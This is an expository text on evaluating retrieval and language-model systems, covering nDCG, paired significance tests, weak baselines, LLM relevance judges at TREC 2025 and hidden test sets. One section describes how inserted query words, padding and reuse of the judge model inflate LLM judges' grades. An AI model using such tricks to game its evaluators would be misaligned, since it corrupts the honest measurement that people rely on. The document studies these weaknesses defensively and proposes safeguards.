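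Suppose the document at rank 1 has a gain of 1, the document at rank 3 has a gain of 3, and the collection holds no other relevant documents. DCG is 1 + 3/2 = 2.5. The best ranking would have put the document with the higher gain first and the other second, for a DCG of 3 + 1/1.585 = 3.63, so nDCG is 0.69. If the system had swapped its two documents, nDCG would have been 0.96, while AP would have stayed at 0.83. Some researchers use 2^g − 1 as the gain instead of g, which widens the gap between grades, so an nDCG figure means little without its formula and cut-off.

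Researchers often report several measures. Zobel, Webber and colleagues (2011), in *Principles for Robust Evaluation Infrastructure*, argue that this adds little evidence, because most measures give very similar results about which systems are good. For example, gains on precision at 10, precision at 20 and average precision are mostly the same gain measured three times.

### Scores from different collections

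The user in the AP example sees the same list whether the score is 0.83 or 0.56. Only R differs, and R depends on the collection and on how thoroughly the assessors searched it. This is one reason scores from different TRECs cannot be compared directly. Another is that some years' topics are harder.

Standardised scores partly correct for differences in topic difficulty. Researchers run a fixed set of reference systems on every topic, subtract their average score from the new system's score, and divide by the standard deviation of the reference scores. If a system scores 0.40 on a hard topic where the reference systems average 0.30 with a standard deviation of 0.10, its standardised score is +1. If it scores 0.60 on an easy topic where the reference systems also average 0.60, its standardised score is 0, although its raw score is higher. The method requires old runs or old systems that still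 work. Zobel and colleagues could use it because TREC had kept an archive of its runs.

### The paired t-test

Topic difficulty is a nuisance even within one collection, because scores usually vary far more between topics than between systems. The remedy is to compare two systems on each topic separately. Here are invented AP scores for systems A and B on five topics:

| Topic | A | B | Difference (B − A) |
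|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.04 |
| 2 | 0.62 | 0.65 | 0.03 |
| 3 | 0.35 | 0.41 | 0.06 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.00 |
| 5 | 0.23 | 0.30 | 0.07 |
| Mean | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.04 |

The paired t-test uses only the last column. It divides the mean difference by the standard error, which is the standard deviation s of the differences over the square root of the number of topics n:

t = mean difference / (s/√n)

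Here s is 0.027, the standard error is 0.027/√5 = 0.012, and t is about 3.3. With five topics, t must be above 2.78 or below −2.78 to be significant at the usual 5 per cent level. The p-value is 0.03, so if the systems were equally good over all topics of this kind, a gap at least this large would turn up in about three tests in a hundred.

An unpaired test, which treats the two columns as separate samples, would give a t of 0.23, nowhere near significance. Scores range from 0.10 to 0.80 across topics, and this variation would obscure the difference of 0.04 between the systems. Pairing removes the variation between topics, since a hard topic is hard for both systems.

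Other tests use less of the information. The sign test counts only which system won each topic, and the Wilcoxon test ranks the differences by size. With four wins and a tie, both give a p-value of 0.125 here. Sanderson and Zobel (2005), in *Information retrieval system evaluation*, compared the tests on search results and found the t-test highly reliable, more so than the other two and far more so than the informal habit of trusting any large percentage gain. B's lead over A is almost 10 per cent, but that figure doesn't show whether the lead is consistent.

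A significant result supports only the claim that B would probably also beat A on new topics of the same kind, with the same documents and style of judging. Users might never notice a gain of 0.04, and with enough topics even a trivial difference becomes significant. A nonsignificant result doesn't show that the systems are equal, since the test may have had too few topics to detect a difference. The t-test takes the judgments as given, so it cannot correct for relevant documents that nobody judged.

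A significance test only helps judge whether a result would hold for more topics of the same kind. Sanderson and Braschler describe early web tests at TREC in which methods based on the links between pages, such as PageRank, seemed to bring little or no benefit. This result was misleading because people had written the topics by hand without much attention to what users typed into web search engines. A significance test could not have revealed the problem, since more topics of the same kind would have led to the same wrong answer.

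### Tests with right and wrong answers

The same arithmetic applies when language models answer a fixed set of questions, each marked right or wrong. Suppose model A gets 400 of 500 questions right and model B gets 385, or 80 and 77 per cent. The standard error of a proportion p is √(p(1 − p)/n), which is 1.8 percentage points for A and 1.9 for B. Error bars of two standard errors on each side overlap widely. If the two scores came from separate sets of questions, the standard error of the gap would be 2.6 points, and A's 3-point lead could easily be luck.

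But both models answered the same questions. Suppose both were right on 370 and both wrong on 85, while only A was right on 30 and only B on 15. Each question scores +1 if only A was right, −1 if only B was, and 0 otherwise. The mean difference is still 3 points, but the standard error falls to 1.3 points and t is about 2.2, which is significant at the 5 per cent level. Overlapping error bars are therefore a poor reason to call two models equal. Readers cannot do this paired test from the two percentages alone, which is a good reason to publish results for every question.

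The calculation assumes that the questions are independent. If the 500 questions cover 50 passages, with ten questions on each, a model that misreads a passage may get several of its questions wrong, so the standard error should be calculated from differences between passages. Language models can also answer the same question differently on a second attempt. Averaging several attempts reduces this noise, but only adding more questions can reduce the uncertainty from the choice of questions.

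### How many topics a test needs

TREC's usual 50 topics started as a rule of thumb. Buckley and Voorhees (2000) tested it in *Evaluating Evaluation Measure Stability* by comparing nine search methods on 21 sets of queries. For each pair of methods, they counted how many query sets each method won, treating very close scores as ties. If one method won on most of the sets, they counted each win by the other as an error. They concluded that a good experiment needs at least 25 queries and that 50 is better.

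Precision in the top 30 documents had about twice the error rate of average precision. For precision in the top ten, Buckley and Voorhees advised researchers to use many more than 50 queries or to require a very large difference before calling one method better. Precision in the top ten may be less reliable because it can take only eleven values on each query, so one relevant document more or less changes it a lot, while average precision depends on the position of every relevant document.

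Two years later, in *The Effect of Topic Set Size on Retrieval Experiment Error*, Voorhees and Buckley (2002) asked how often a different set of topics of the same size would reverse the conclusion about which system is better. They measured this directly for sets of up to 25 topics and extrapolated to larger ones. The error rates were higher than they had expected. Sanderson and Zobel later argued that such experiments had overestimated the error of significance tests, so a researcher who runs a t-test is better protected against a wrong conclusion than one who looks only at the difference in scores.

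The number of topics needed depends mostly on the size of the difference. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true difference d at the 5 per cent level, an experimenter needs roughly

n = (2.8 × s/d)²

topics, where s is again the standard deviation of the per-topic differences. If s is 0.10, about 50 topics are enough for a difference of 0.04. A difference of 0.02 needs about 200, and 0.01 needs about 800. Halving the difference quadruples the work.

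Zobel and colleagues used this kind of power analysis to argue, in hindsight, that TREC's topic sets are too small. Fifty topics reliably reveal only fairly large effects, and in their view even a hundred are almost certainly too few to detect a small but reliable improvement. They suspect that this held back research, because researchers could not show that small, consistent gains were real. Search companies can run much larger tests. Sanderson and Braschler cite a Yahoo! collection with 2,021 queries and a Microsoft one with 10,680, but they point out that collections this large are rarely necessary, since 50 topics can be enough to reveal an important difference between two systems.

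A test collection can cover more topics without more judging if assessors judge fewer documents per topic. Sanderson and Zobel objected that comparisons between precision at 10 and average precision had left out the assessors' effort. Precision at 10 requires judgments on only ten documents per system and topic, so the same effort covers many more topics. They concluded that assessors' time would be better spent on more topics, each judged in less detail. For example, the 86,830 judgments made for TREC-8 would cover 868 topics at 100 documents each.

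This is good advice for comparing systems already in the test. But in a collection that others will reuse, shallow judging leaves more relevant documents unjudged, which is a reasonable argument for NIST's use of 50 thoroughly judged topics.

### Dozens of runs at once

At a 5 per cent significance level, about one comparison in twenty between equally good systems will look significant by chance. That may be acceptable for one planned comparison, but a campaign with 40 runs has 780 pairs. If all 40 runs were equally good, about 39 pairs would look significant on average. The 129 runs at TREC-8 form 8,256 pairs, of which about 413 would look significant under the same assumption.

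The simplest protection is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of comparisons. For 780 pairs, each p-value must be below 0.05/780, or about 0.00006. This keeps the chance of one or more false alarms below 5 per cent, but it also misses many real differences, especially with only 50 topics. Organisers miss fewer if they decide beforehand which comparisons matter and test only those. Testing each of 39 runs against one reference run, for instance, requires a p-value below about 0.0013.

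It is not always obvious how many comparisons to correct for. Yang, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *Critically Examining the "Neural Hype"*, used five neural models to reorder the results of a strong word-matching system. Only DRMM brought a significant gain, with a p-value of 0.0032. As Yang and colleagues note, this is still significant under the Bonferroni limit of 0.01 for five comparisons. But they tested every model under two ways of splitting the data and reported two measures. That makes 20 comparisons and a limit of 0.0025, which DRMM would narrowly miss. Correcting for 20 is probably too strict, because the measures and the splits overlap heavily, and DRMM did better than the other models in all four combinations of split and measure.

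In a campaign, at least everyone can see how many runs there were, but readers of a research paper seldom know how many versions its authors tried before reporting the best one.

### Gains that do not add up

A paired test can also give a correct but unhelpful result. If a researcher compares a new method with a poor system, a significant gain shows only that the method beats a poor system. Outside a campaign, the researcher chooses the system used for comparison, called the baseline.

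*Improvements That Don't Add Up* (Armstrong, Moffat and colleagues, 2009) surveyed a decade of such comparisons, using results on TREC collections from papers at SIGIR, the main conference on search research, between 1998 and 2008, and at CIKM, a related conference, from 2004. A workshop version of the survey, *Relative Significance is Insufficient* (Armstrong, Zobel and colleagues), covers 108 papers, 87 of them from SIGIR. Dozens of experiments reported improvements, often statistically significant ones, yet scores on the ad hoc collections showed no upward trend over the decade. Baselines often scored below the median run originally submitted to TREC, and only a handful of experiments beat the best automatic run.

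On the TREC-7 collection, the free search system Terrier reached a mean average precision of 0.248, higher than all but four of the results published after its release in 2005. Researchers also kept altering the data, which made papers hard to compare. The 108 papers in the survey had cut and combined just 11 base collections into 83 different ones. Armstrong and colleagues concede that the best of many TREC runs owes something to luck and is a harsh standard. Still, later researchers could learn from the published judgments, which the original entrants did not have. Progress was also possible, since scores on a web task from 2003 rose over the years.

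Published papers might be a poor record of the field, so the group also looked at TREC itself. In *Has Adhoc Retrieval Improved Since 1994?*, Armstrong, Moffat and colleagues (2009) ran five public search systems in 17 configurations on nine TREC collections from 1994 to 2005. Because these systems stayed the same, their scores showed how hard each collection was. Relative to those scores, neither the median nor the best TREC entries had improved. This seems to conflict with the results for Cornell's SMART system, which doubled its effectiveness between its 1992 and 1998 versions. The results are easiest to reconcile if much of SMART's gain came in the first couple of years.

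The survey's charts may have made the situation look worse than it was. Kharazmi, Scholer and colleagues (2016), in *Examining Additivity and Weak Baselines*, point out that the best TREC runs had often used the full text of each topic, while many later experiments used only the short title. When they compared title-only results with each other, published work had beaten the TREC record more than once on every collection they re-examined, and most published results had beaten it on two of them. They agree that weak baselines were common, but their comparison casts doubt on the often-cited claim that ad hoc search had not improved at all.

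Weak baselines would matter less if gains from different techniques added up. Suppose one researcher raises a basic system's score from 0.20 to 0.23 by adding synonyms to the query, and another gets the same gain by adding words from the top-ranked documents. Both gains may be statistically significant, but if the two methods mostly find the same extra documents, using them together might give 0.235 instead of 0.26. When Armstrong and colleagues switched common techniques on and off in one search engine, the gains added up on average, but not in every combination.

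Kharazmi and colleagues found that gains from newer techniques accumulated much less. They took 71 runs from TREC's web track and applied nine versions of diversification, which reorders results so that the top ones cover different aspects of a query. One version, which used TREC's own list of the aspects, significantly improved 18 of the 19 weakest runs, 25 of the 42 in the middle and only one of the ten strongest. Versions without such a list tended to make strong runs significantly worse. An ideal reordering of the same documents scored on average 24 per cent higher than the diversified runs, so the strong runs still had room for improvement. Testing a technique on many weak baselines gave, at best, some assurance that it would not seriously harm a strong system.

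The warning from 2009 did not change practice much. Lin (2018), in *The Neural Hype and Comparisons Against Weak Baselines*, compared the results of two recent papers on neural rankers with those of an older method. This method combined BM25, a word-matching formula from the 1990s, with RM3, which expands the query with words from the top-ranked documents. After careful tuning, it scored 0.297 on the collection from TREC's 2004 Robust track, the same as the best neural model in one paper. The other paper's best model scored 0.272 against 0.299 for the older method, although that paper's main experiments were on different data. Lin suspects that researchers, without intending to deceive, put less effort into tuning baselines than their own methods because a better baseline makes the reported gain smaller.

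Two papers are weak evidence about a whole field, so Yang, Lin and colleagues gathered every paper they could find with results on the same collection. Of the 109 papers that reported usable average precision scores, 36 had a baseline below the median TREC run of 2004. Only six reported a score above the best TREC run, and the highest score dated from 2009. Some of the papers were about speed or other matters rather than record scores. DRMM, the neural model that passed the significance test, raised the strong baseline from 0.303 to 0.315. This score was better than those in 98 of the 109 papers but well below the 2009 record of 0.369.

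These results cover neural ranking only up to about 2018. Yang and colleagues mention a 2019 neural ranker with an nDCG of 0.538 in the top 20, compared with 0.472 for their own best result. They had to leave it out of the survey because its developers had not reported average precision.

A campaign avoids much of this trouble because entrants are compared with one another and the organisers publish every score. Armstrong and colleagues tried to extend that advantage to ordinary papers with evaluatIR.org, a public database where researchers could compare a new run with earlier ones on the same collection. Two years later, Zobel and colleagues reported that researchers appeared to be slow to adopt it. Armstrong and colleagues had foreseen that authors who made the comparison would risk having their papers rejected, because few new methods could compete with the established systems.

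## Language models as judges

More topics and deeper pools make a test more reliable but take more of assessors' time. Since 2023, researchers have tried to save that time by using a large language model as the assessor, called an LLM judge. In May 2023, researchers at Microsoft's search engine Bing announced that they were using GPT-4 to label documents, having found its labels as accurate as those of paid crowd workers (Alaofi, Arabzadeh and colleagues, *Generative Information Retrieval Evaluation*, 2024).

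### How a model grades a document

The model receives a prompt with the query, one passage and a description of the grades. *Criteria-Based LLM Relevance Judgments* (Farzi, 2025) uses a common four-level scale. A passage gets 0 if it is unrelated to the query, 1 if it is related but does not answer it, 2 if it contains some answer that is unclear or buried in other material, and 3 if it is devoted to the query and contains the exact answer. The model replies with a single number. A script repeats this for every query-passage pair, and the ordinary scoring software then uses the grades as if a person had assigned them. The best-known prompt of this kind is UMBRELA, an open-source reproduction of Bing's prompt.

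According to Farzi, such judges regularly rank systems almost as human assessors do, with a Kendall's tau above 0.9. Agreement on single passages is much lower, at about 0.40 on Cohen's kappa, which corrects for lucky matches:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose a model and a person each call half of the passages relevant. They would agree on 50 per cent by chance. If they agree on 70 per cent, kappa is (0.7 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5) = 0.4. The model can disagree with the person on three passages in ten and still produce nearly the same ranking of systems.

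Small changes in the prompt's wording can alter the grades, and the effect differs between models. Farzi addresses this by asking for four separate grades (for exactness, topicality, coverage and context) and combining them in a final prompt, so a person can check where a label came from.

### The 2025 track on retrieval-augmented generation

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a system first searches for documents and then has a language model write an answer from them. TREC has run a track on it since 2024. Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues (2026), in *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track*, describe the second year, which had four tasks:

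- **Retrieval:** return the 100 best passages from a fixed web collection.
- **Augmented generation:** write an answer of at most 400 words from passages that the organisers supply, with citations for the sentences.
- **Retrieval-augmented generation:** find the passages and write the answer.
- **Relevance judgment:** grade passages as a human assessor would.

The topics were 105 "narratives" of two or three sentences, which the organisers generated automatically from clusters of related search queries. One covered the social impact of sport, including athletes' pay, inclusion, culture and business, and the effects of new equipment, training and attitudes. Two GPT models split each narrative into smaller questions, called sub-narratives (nine for the sports narrative), and people checked the result.

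A passage got a grade of 2 for covering one sub-narrative, 3 for two or three, and 4 for four or more. A passage that covered none got 1 if it was related and 0 if not. The automatic judges, an ensemble of models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba, used the same sub-narratives and were also prompted to lower the grade of passages with much irrelevant material.

Twelve groups submitted 46 retrieval runs. NIST's assessors had time to judge only 22 of the 105 narratives, and only documents from each group's three highest-priority runs. The scores below are nDCG over the top 30 passages, averaged over those 22 narratives.

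| Run | Score from people | Rank | Score from models | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4method_merge | 0.693 | 1 | 0.676 | 1 |
| lucerank | 0.681 | 2 | 0.660 | 2 |
| hltcoe-searcher | 0.657 | 4 | 0.613 | 8 |
| qwen_splade | 0.652 | 5 | 0.653 | 3 |
| ret-gemma | 0.644 | 9 | 0.637 | 5 |
| rag25_test_rankqwen3 | 0.646 | 7 | 0.615 | 7 |

The 46 runs form 1,035 pairs, and the human and model scores order only 41 of them differently, so tau is about 0.92. Agreement is weaker among the best runs. Both sets of scores have the same top ten, but they order 11 of the 45 pairs within it differently, which gives a tau of 0.51. These ten runs lie within 0.07 of one another, and a second human assessor might have reordered them too, so the disagreement is not necessarily due to errors by the models. But researchers care most about the order of the best systems, and the overall tau of 0.92 is a poor guide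 to how well the scores agree on it.

Agreement on single labels was low. In the relevance judgment task, five groups submitted 36 runs, and the best run matched the assessors on 34 per cent of the labels, with a kappa of 0.21. Two other runs matched 32 per cent but had kappas of 0.00 and 0.01, so they did no better than chance. People also disagree about fine grades, and Parry and colleagues found an agreement of only 0.15 between them.

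### Scoring a long answer by its facts

Because written answers have no ranked list to score, the track used nuggets, which are short statements of fact that a good answer should contain. A program called AutoNuggetizer has several models extract candidate nuggets from the relevant passages. GPT-4.1 then merges the lists, and the program labels each nugget "vital" if a good answer must include it or "okay" if it is merely useful. In a separate step, an assessor or a model judges whether each answer fully supports, partly supports or omits each nugget.

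The overview gives this example for one answer to the sports narrative:

| Nugget | Importance | In the answer? |
|---|---|---|
| Athletes' pay is highly unequal and controversial | vital | fully |
| International events foster national pride | vital | partly |
| Business interests shape pay, media rights and management | vital | partly |
| Sport fosters social cohesion | okay | fully |
| Major leagues profit most from broadcasting, sponsors and merchandise | okay | no |

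The track's main measure, the strict vital score, is the share of vital nuggets that the answer fully supports. Here it is 1/3 (0.33), because partial support earns no credit. A second measure counts the sub-narratives with at least one fully supported nugget.

Neither measure checks whether the cited passages support the answer. To check this, an assessor compared each sentence with the first passage it cited and gave 1 for full support, 0.5 for partial support and 0 for none. The run that scored highest on this check, no-llm-refined, averaged 0.84, but its answers left out nearly all the vital information, and its strict vital score of 0.06 was the lowest of the 20 runs that people scored in full.

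The organisers also tested how much of the nugget scoring they could automate. Agreement with the fully human strict vital scores was weakest when models did everything. It improved when people judged the passages from which the nuggets came, and was strongest when people also edited the nuggets and GPT-4.1 only checked the answers against them. Even then, with the same nuggets, GPT-4.1 gave all 20 runs a higher strict vital score than the assessors did, with an average of 0.34 compared with 0.25.

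### Why averages agree better than single narratives

Upadhyay and colleagues compared human and model judgments in three ways. They correlated the runs' average scores, the scores on each narrative separately, and the scores for all combinations of run and narrative at once. The average scores agreed closely, but the scores for single narratives agreed much less closely.

Averaging has this effect whenever the errors are partly independent. Suppose the model's score for a run on one narrative typically differs from the human score by 0.10 in either direction. Over 22 narratives, most of these errors cancel, and the average is off by about 0.10/√22 ≈ 0.02. The runs' average scores ranged from 0.26 to 0.69, so an error of 0.02 seldom changes their order, whereas an error of 0.10 on a single narrative often does.

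If a model judge scores every run too generously by about the same amount, averaging over topics does not remove the error, but the ranking hardly changes. An error that favours one kind of system on every topic is more dangerous. Averaging does not remove it either, and it barely lowers tau if few runs are of that kind. Average scores also don't show developers which topics their systems fail on, and learning this is a major reason to enter a campaign.

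### A track that lost its human judges

The organisers of another TREC track in 2025, the Million Large Language Models track, had to rely on a model more than they had intended. Systems received a question and had to rank more than a thousand language models by how well each would probably answer it. *Overview of the TREC 2025 Million Large Language Models Track* (Kanoulas, Eustratiadis and colleagues, 2026) explains that the organisers simulated these language models by giving one model access to 1,131 different document collections. Six groups submitted 19 runs.

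NIST's assessors wrote 50 test questions that three existing models had answered badly. The assessors were to grade a pool of answers from the models that entrants ranked highest, but this plan "was not fully implemented". NIST supplied reference answers for 37 of the questions. GPT-5 compared every model's answer with the reference and gave 2 for an expert answer, 1 for a partial one and 0 for none.

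People still decided what a correct answer was, which makes the judge's job easier than grading from the question alone. But GPT-5 accepted no answer to 21 of the 37 questions. A question that every model fails cannot help rank the models, so the test effectively had 16 topics, well below the 25 that Buckley and Voorhees considered the minimum. Without human grades, nobody can tell how many of the 21 questions really received no good answer and how many GPT-5 graded too strictly.

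### When the judge is also a contestant

Upadhyay, Lin and colleagues argued from the 2024 RAG track that automatic judgments could replace human ones for ranking runs, and that adding some human work brought little benefit. The 2025 overview calls the automatic method a "reliable run-level surrogate" for human judging. Ian Soboroff of NIST, who helped coordinate the track's human assessors, argues the opposite in *Don't use LLMs to make relevance judgments* (2025). Charles Clarke and Laura Dietz make a similar case in *LLM-based relevance assessment still can't replace human relevance assessment* (2024).

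Their main argument is that judging relevance and searching are the same task, since an LLM judge and a search system both predict which documents a person would find relevant. If an evaluation uses the judge's predictions as the correct answers, no system can be measured as better than the judge, and systems that resemble the judge get an unfair advantage.

Suppose an entrant retrieves four passages, uses a model to grade them, and sorts them by grade. The organisers happen to use the same model as their judge. A rival's better system returns the same passages in the order people would prefer.

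| Passage | Grade from people | Grade from the model | Entrant's rank | Rival's rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| B | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| C | 0 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 4 | 4 |

With the human grades, the rival's nDCG is 1.00 and the entrant's is 0.65. With the model's grades, the entrant's is 1.00 and the rival's is 0.79. The entrant gets the highest possible score because the same model produced both its ranking and the grades, a problem called circularity. The rival loses points wherever it is right and the model is wrong.

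In *Re-Rankers as Relevance Judges*, Meng, Mo and colleagues (2026) tested eight rerankers, which are models that reorder an initial list of results, from the monoT5, RankLLaMA and Rank1 families. They used each one to judge all eight rerankers and the plain word-matching list they started from. Every judge tended to give the highest scores to its own reranked list and to those of its family. Each of the two RankLLaMA models, one smaller and one larger, ranked itself first and the other second.

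The judges also favoured some other families. Those based on monoT5 and RankLLaMA gave each other high scores but sometimes placed Rank1 barely above word matching. On the 2019 Deep Learning data, the smallest Rank1 model had a mean average precision of 0.402 under human judgments, against 0.248 for word matching. The 0.402 is probably too low, because assessors had never judged many of the passages Rank1 put near the top.

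The usual check would not have revealed this bias. When the smaller RankLLaMA model judged the 37 runs that groups submitted to TREC in 2019, the tau between its ranking and the assessors' ranking was 0.889. Tau can therefore be high over many different runs even when a model strongly favours a few of them, which weakens the main evidence for automatic judging.

The 2025 RAG track gives less reason for concern. Of the 20 runs with full human scores, three have names that indicate GPT-4.1 wrote the answers. Their strict vital scores were 0.07 to 0.11 higher when GPT-4.1 rather than people checked the answers, about the same increase as for the average run. The organisers' retrieval run, reranked by a Qwen model, came seventh both with the human judges and with an ensemble that included another Qwen model. But run names do not list every model in a system, and none of these entrants is known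 to have optimised against the judge.

Alaofi and colleagues defend LLM judges with the idea of "slow search". A search engine must answer in a fraction of a second, while a judge can be a much larger and slower model. The judge is then a better search system used to evaluate and train a faster one. This defence is reasonable for a company testing its own product, as long as the judge is better. In an open campaign, however, entrants may be able to use the same model as the organisers, in which case the system being tested and the judge are identical.

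Human judgments also limit what a test can measure, as Parry and colleagues showed. But an entrant can build a language model judge into its search engine, which it cannot do with a human assessor at NIST.

### Generous grades and shared opinions

Many experiments have found that LLM judges grade too high. Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores*, compared four small open models with the assessors of the 2019 and 2020 Deep Learning tracks. When the models chose only between relevant and not relevant, they overrated 19 to 45 per cent of the passages and underrated 2 to 11 per cent. With four grades, they overrated 45 to 67 per cent. The models assigned almost the same probability to their wrong labels as to their right ones, so organisers could not find the errors by looking for low confidence.

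Part of the problem is that the models often get too little information about what the searcher wants. In *Formalized Information Needs Improve Large-Language-Model Relevance Judgments*, Keller, Fröbe and colleagues (2026) gave four larger models either the bare query or a full topic, written by another model, with a description and rules about what counts as relevant. The models labelled 71 per cent of the 2019 passages relevant with the query alone and 60 per cent with the full topic, compared with 44 per cent for human judges. For 2020, the figures were 63, 51 and 32 per cent. TREC's old practice of writing out each topic therefore helps models too, though it removed less than half of their excess over the human figure in 2019.

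A lenient judge may still rank systems correctly, but comparisons between them become unstable if it accepts most passages, as they did with human judges in the 2021 Deep Learning track.

The models' errors also resemble one another. Fröbe, Parry and colleagues reported in 2025 that LLM assessors agree with one another more than with human assessors. According to Meng and colleagues, the same study found that LLM judges favour search systems built on LLMs. If models learned from similar text and make the same mistakes, a majority vote among them mostly repeats those mistakes, and their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among independent judges. In the RAG track's relevance judgment task, a run that the organisers labelled as an ensemble had a kappa of 0.18, slightly below the 0.21 of the best single model.

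### Text that misleads a judge

A judge that reacts to the wrong features of a text can also be fooled on purpose. Alaofi, Thomas, Scholer and Sanderson showed in 2024 that LLM judges gave inflated grades to irrelevant passages that contained the words of the query. Yu and colleagues examined this more closely by adding one sentence to the start of passages that both people and models had rejected. For the query "do goldfish grow", they tried three kinds of sentence:

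- An answer without the query's words, stating that "these orange cyprinids" continue to increase in size throughout their lives.
- A meaningless sentence containing the words "goldfish" and "grow".
- The query itself.

Adding the query distorted the grades most. Gemma, a small model from Google, gave most of these irrelevant passages the top grade, while Mistral and Qwen were fairly robust. The meaningless sentence also raised some grades, though Qwen still mostly gave 0. When the sentence answered the query, most models gave a 1 or a 2 and rarely a 3. Yu and colleagues interpret this as a failure to recognise meaning without matching words, but a 2 is arguably correct, since on the usual scale that grade is for an answer hidden among other material.

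The largest of these four models has eight billion parameters, so the results provide little evidence of how easily the much larger judges in the RAG track could be fooled. They do show that the weakness varies greatly between models. A judge's tau with human rankings would not reveal the weakness unless some entrant had exploited it.

How much entrants can tailor text to the judge depends on the task. In the retrieval task, they choose passages from a fixed collection and cannot edit them, although they can prefer passages that repeat the query. In the generation tasks, they write the text that the judge reads. Nothing technical prevents them from repeating the question, padding the answer or adding phrases that raised the grade in private tests. Yu and colleagues found that shortening a passage without changing its meaning lowered its grade, while lengthening a poor one often raised it.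 The 400-word limit leaves less room for padding.

### Safeguards

The most useful protection is to have people judge a sample of the topics, so that organisers can measure the error in the automatic scores and correct for it. Suppose a run averages 0.60 on all 105 narratives with automatic judging. On the 22 narratives that people also judged, its average is 0.62 with automatic judging and 0.57 with human judging. Subtracting the difference of 0.05 leaves a corrected score of 0.55. Because each run gets its own correction, this also reduces bias towards particular runs. The correction works only if the sample is typical of the rest. The assessors in the RAG track chose the 22 narratives by preference, and a random draw would be safer. The correction is also uncertain with so few topics, so it cannot determine which of two runs with close scores is better.

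Using several judge models from different companies makes it harder to tailor a system to one of them and averages out the quirks of each, but it does not remove preferences that all the models share. Keeping the judge's identity secret until the runs are in has limited value for the same reason. An entrant could still rerank with another strong model and benefit wherever it agrees with the judge, as the mutual preference between monoT5 and RankLLaMA suggests. Secrecy is more effective against tricks that work on one model, such as repeating the query, which works on Gemma.

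Organisers can also plant passages with known defects among the real ones, as Yu and colleagues did, and reject a judge that accepts them. They can ask entrants to declare which models their systems contain, then compare the human and automatic scores of runs that share a model with the judge. The comparison for GPT-4.1 above included only three such runs, too few to rule out a modest advantage.

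### Does cheap judging make campaigns unnecessary?

Campaigns such as TREC were created partly to share the cost of judging, and Alaofi and colleagues ask whether they will continue now that a laboratory can label its own data cheaply. They note that participation in campaigns around the world had already fallen substantially. They link this decline to cheap crowd work and speculate that language models may be "the final nail in the coffin".

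The RAG track received 158 submissions across its four tasks in 2025, which does not suggest that evaluation campaigns are about to end, although one popular track cannot show how campaigns as a whole are doing. If every group built its own test and picked its own judge, results would become as hard to compare as they were before TREC. A group that picks its judge after seeing the scores can skew a comparison more than it could by picking a weak baseline, because it can pick a judge that favors its system.

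Cheap judging by language models removes the need to share the cost of routine labels. Human judgments are still needed to check whether those labels can be trusted, and they still cost money. In 2025, even NIST could provide them for only about a fifth of the RAG narratives.

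## Keeping the answers out of reach: hidden test sets, leakage and contamination

Judging after the deadline is slow and expensive, but it prevents the answers from leaking. When groups submit their runs to TREC, nobody has yet decided which documents are relevant, so there is no answer key to steal or memorise. In *LLM Olympiad*, Cruz and Aji (2026) count TREC's surprise topics and central judging among the precedents for a more secure test of language models.

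This protection ends when NIST publishes the judgments, because anyone who later tests a system on the same collection could have studied them first.

In a prediction contest, the answers exist before the contest opens. For example, customers have already rated the films, or doctors have already diagnosed the patients. The organisers withhold these answers in a hidden test set, and a program can score an entry in seconds. But the organisers must keep the answers secret for as long as the contest runs and make sure that the data they release does not reveal them.

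### The Netflix Prize

*Statistical Significance of the Netflix Challenge* (Feuerverger, He and Khatri, 2012) describes how Netflix divided its data. Entrants received about 100 million ratings, from one to five stars, that 480,189 customers had given to 17,770 films. They also received 2.8 million further pairs of customer and film without the ratings, and had to predict every missing rating.

| Part of the data | Ratings | What entrants could see |
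|---|---|---|
| Training set | 100,480,507 | All the ratings |
| Probe set (part of the training set) | 1,408,395 | All the ratings |
| Quiz set | 1,408,342 | Their overall score after each submission |
| Test set | 1,408,789 | Neither ratings nor scores |

Netflix randomly split one group of ratings into the probe, quiz and test sets, so the three were statistically alike and entrants could use the probe set to estimate their scores. Entrants did not know which of the 2.8 million user-movie pairs belonged to the quiz set and which to the test set. The quiz score appeared on a public leaderboard, but only the test score counted for the prize, so tuning a program to the leaderboard gained an entrant nothing unless the improvement also held on the test set.

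The measure was the root-mean-square error (RMSE):

RMSE = √(Σ (predicted − actual)² / n)

Suppose a program predicts 3.5, 4.2 and 2.0 stars for three films, and the customer gave them 4, 5 and 1. The errors are 0.5, 0.8 and 1.0. Their squares average 0.63, and the square root of that, the RMSE, is 0.79. Because the errors are squared, one error of two stars adds as much to the total as four errors of one star.

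Using each film's average rating as the prediction gave an RMSE of 1.054 on the quiz set. Netflix's Cinematch program reached 0.9525 on the test set. To win the million-dollar prize, a team had to cut Cinematch's figure by 10 per cent, to 0.8572 or less.

On 26 July 2009, BellKor's Pragmatic Chaos submitted predictions with a test RMSE of 0.8567, an improvement of 10.06 per cent. Twenty minutes later The Ensemble, an alliance of many teams, submitted predictions with the same score. The unrounded scores were 0.856704 and 0.856714, but the rules allowed only four decimal places, so the teams tied and the prize went to the earlier submission. The Ensemble would have won on the public quiz set, where it scored 0.8553 against 0.8554.

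Both teams did slightly worse on the test set than on the quiz set, by 0.0013 and 0.0014. Most of this gap probably arose because the test ratings were a little harder to predict, as Cinematch also did worse on them, by 0.0011. The rest could be a sign that the teams had fitted their programs to the public scores.

Kaggle made the design a standard format. Entrants submit predictions for the whole test set without knowing which rows are public. The website shows the score on the public rows during the contest and uses the private rows for the final ranking. Other platforms do the same. Hugging Face's *Understanding the leaderboard* explains that organisers choose what percentage of the test data is public, and that the private scores appear only after the competition ends. Every public score still gives entrants a little information about the hidden answers, which becomes a problem when they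 submit many times.

### When the data gives the answer away

A private test set does not help if the released data contains clues to the answers. *Leakage in data mining* (Kaufman, Rosset and colleagues, 2012) defines leakage as giving a model information about the prediction target that it should not have. *Medical Data Mining* (Rosset, Perlich and colleagues, 2009) gives the example of a model that predicts illness from the number of days a person has missed at work. The model may be very accurate on past records but useless for warning anybody, because people miss work after they fall ill.

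Holding back a test set does not expose the error if its records also include the missed days, because the model will do just as well on those records.

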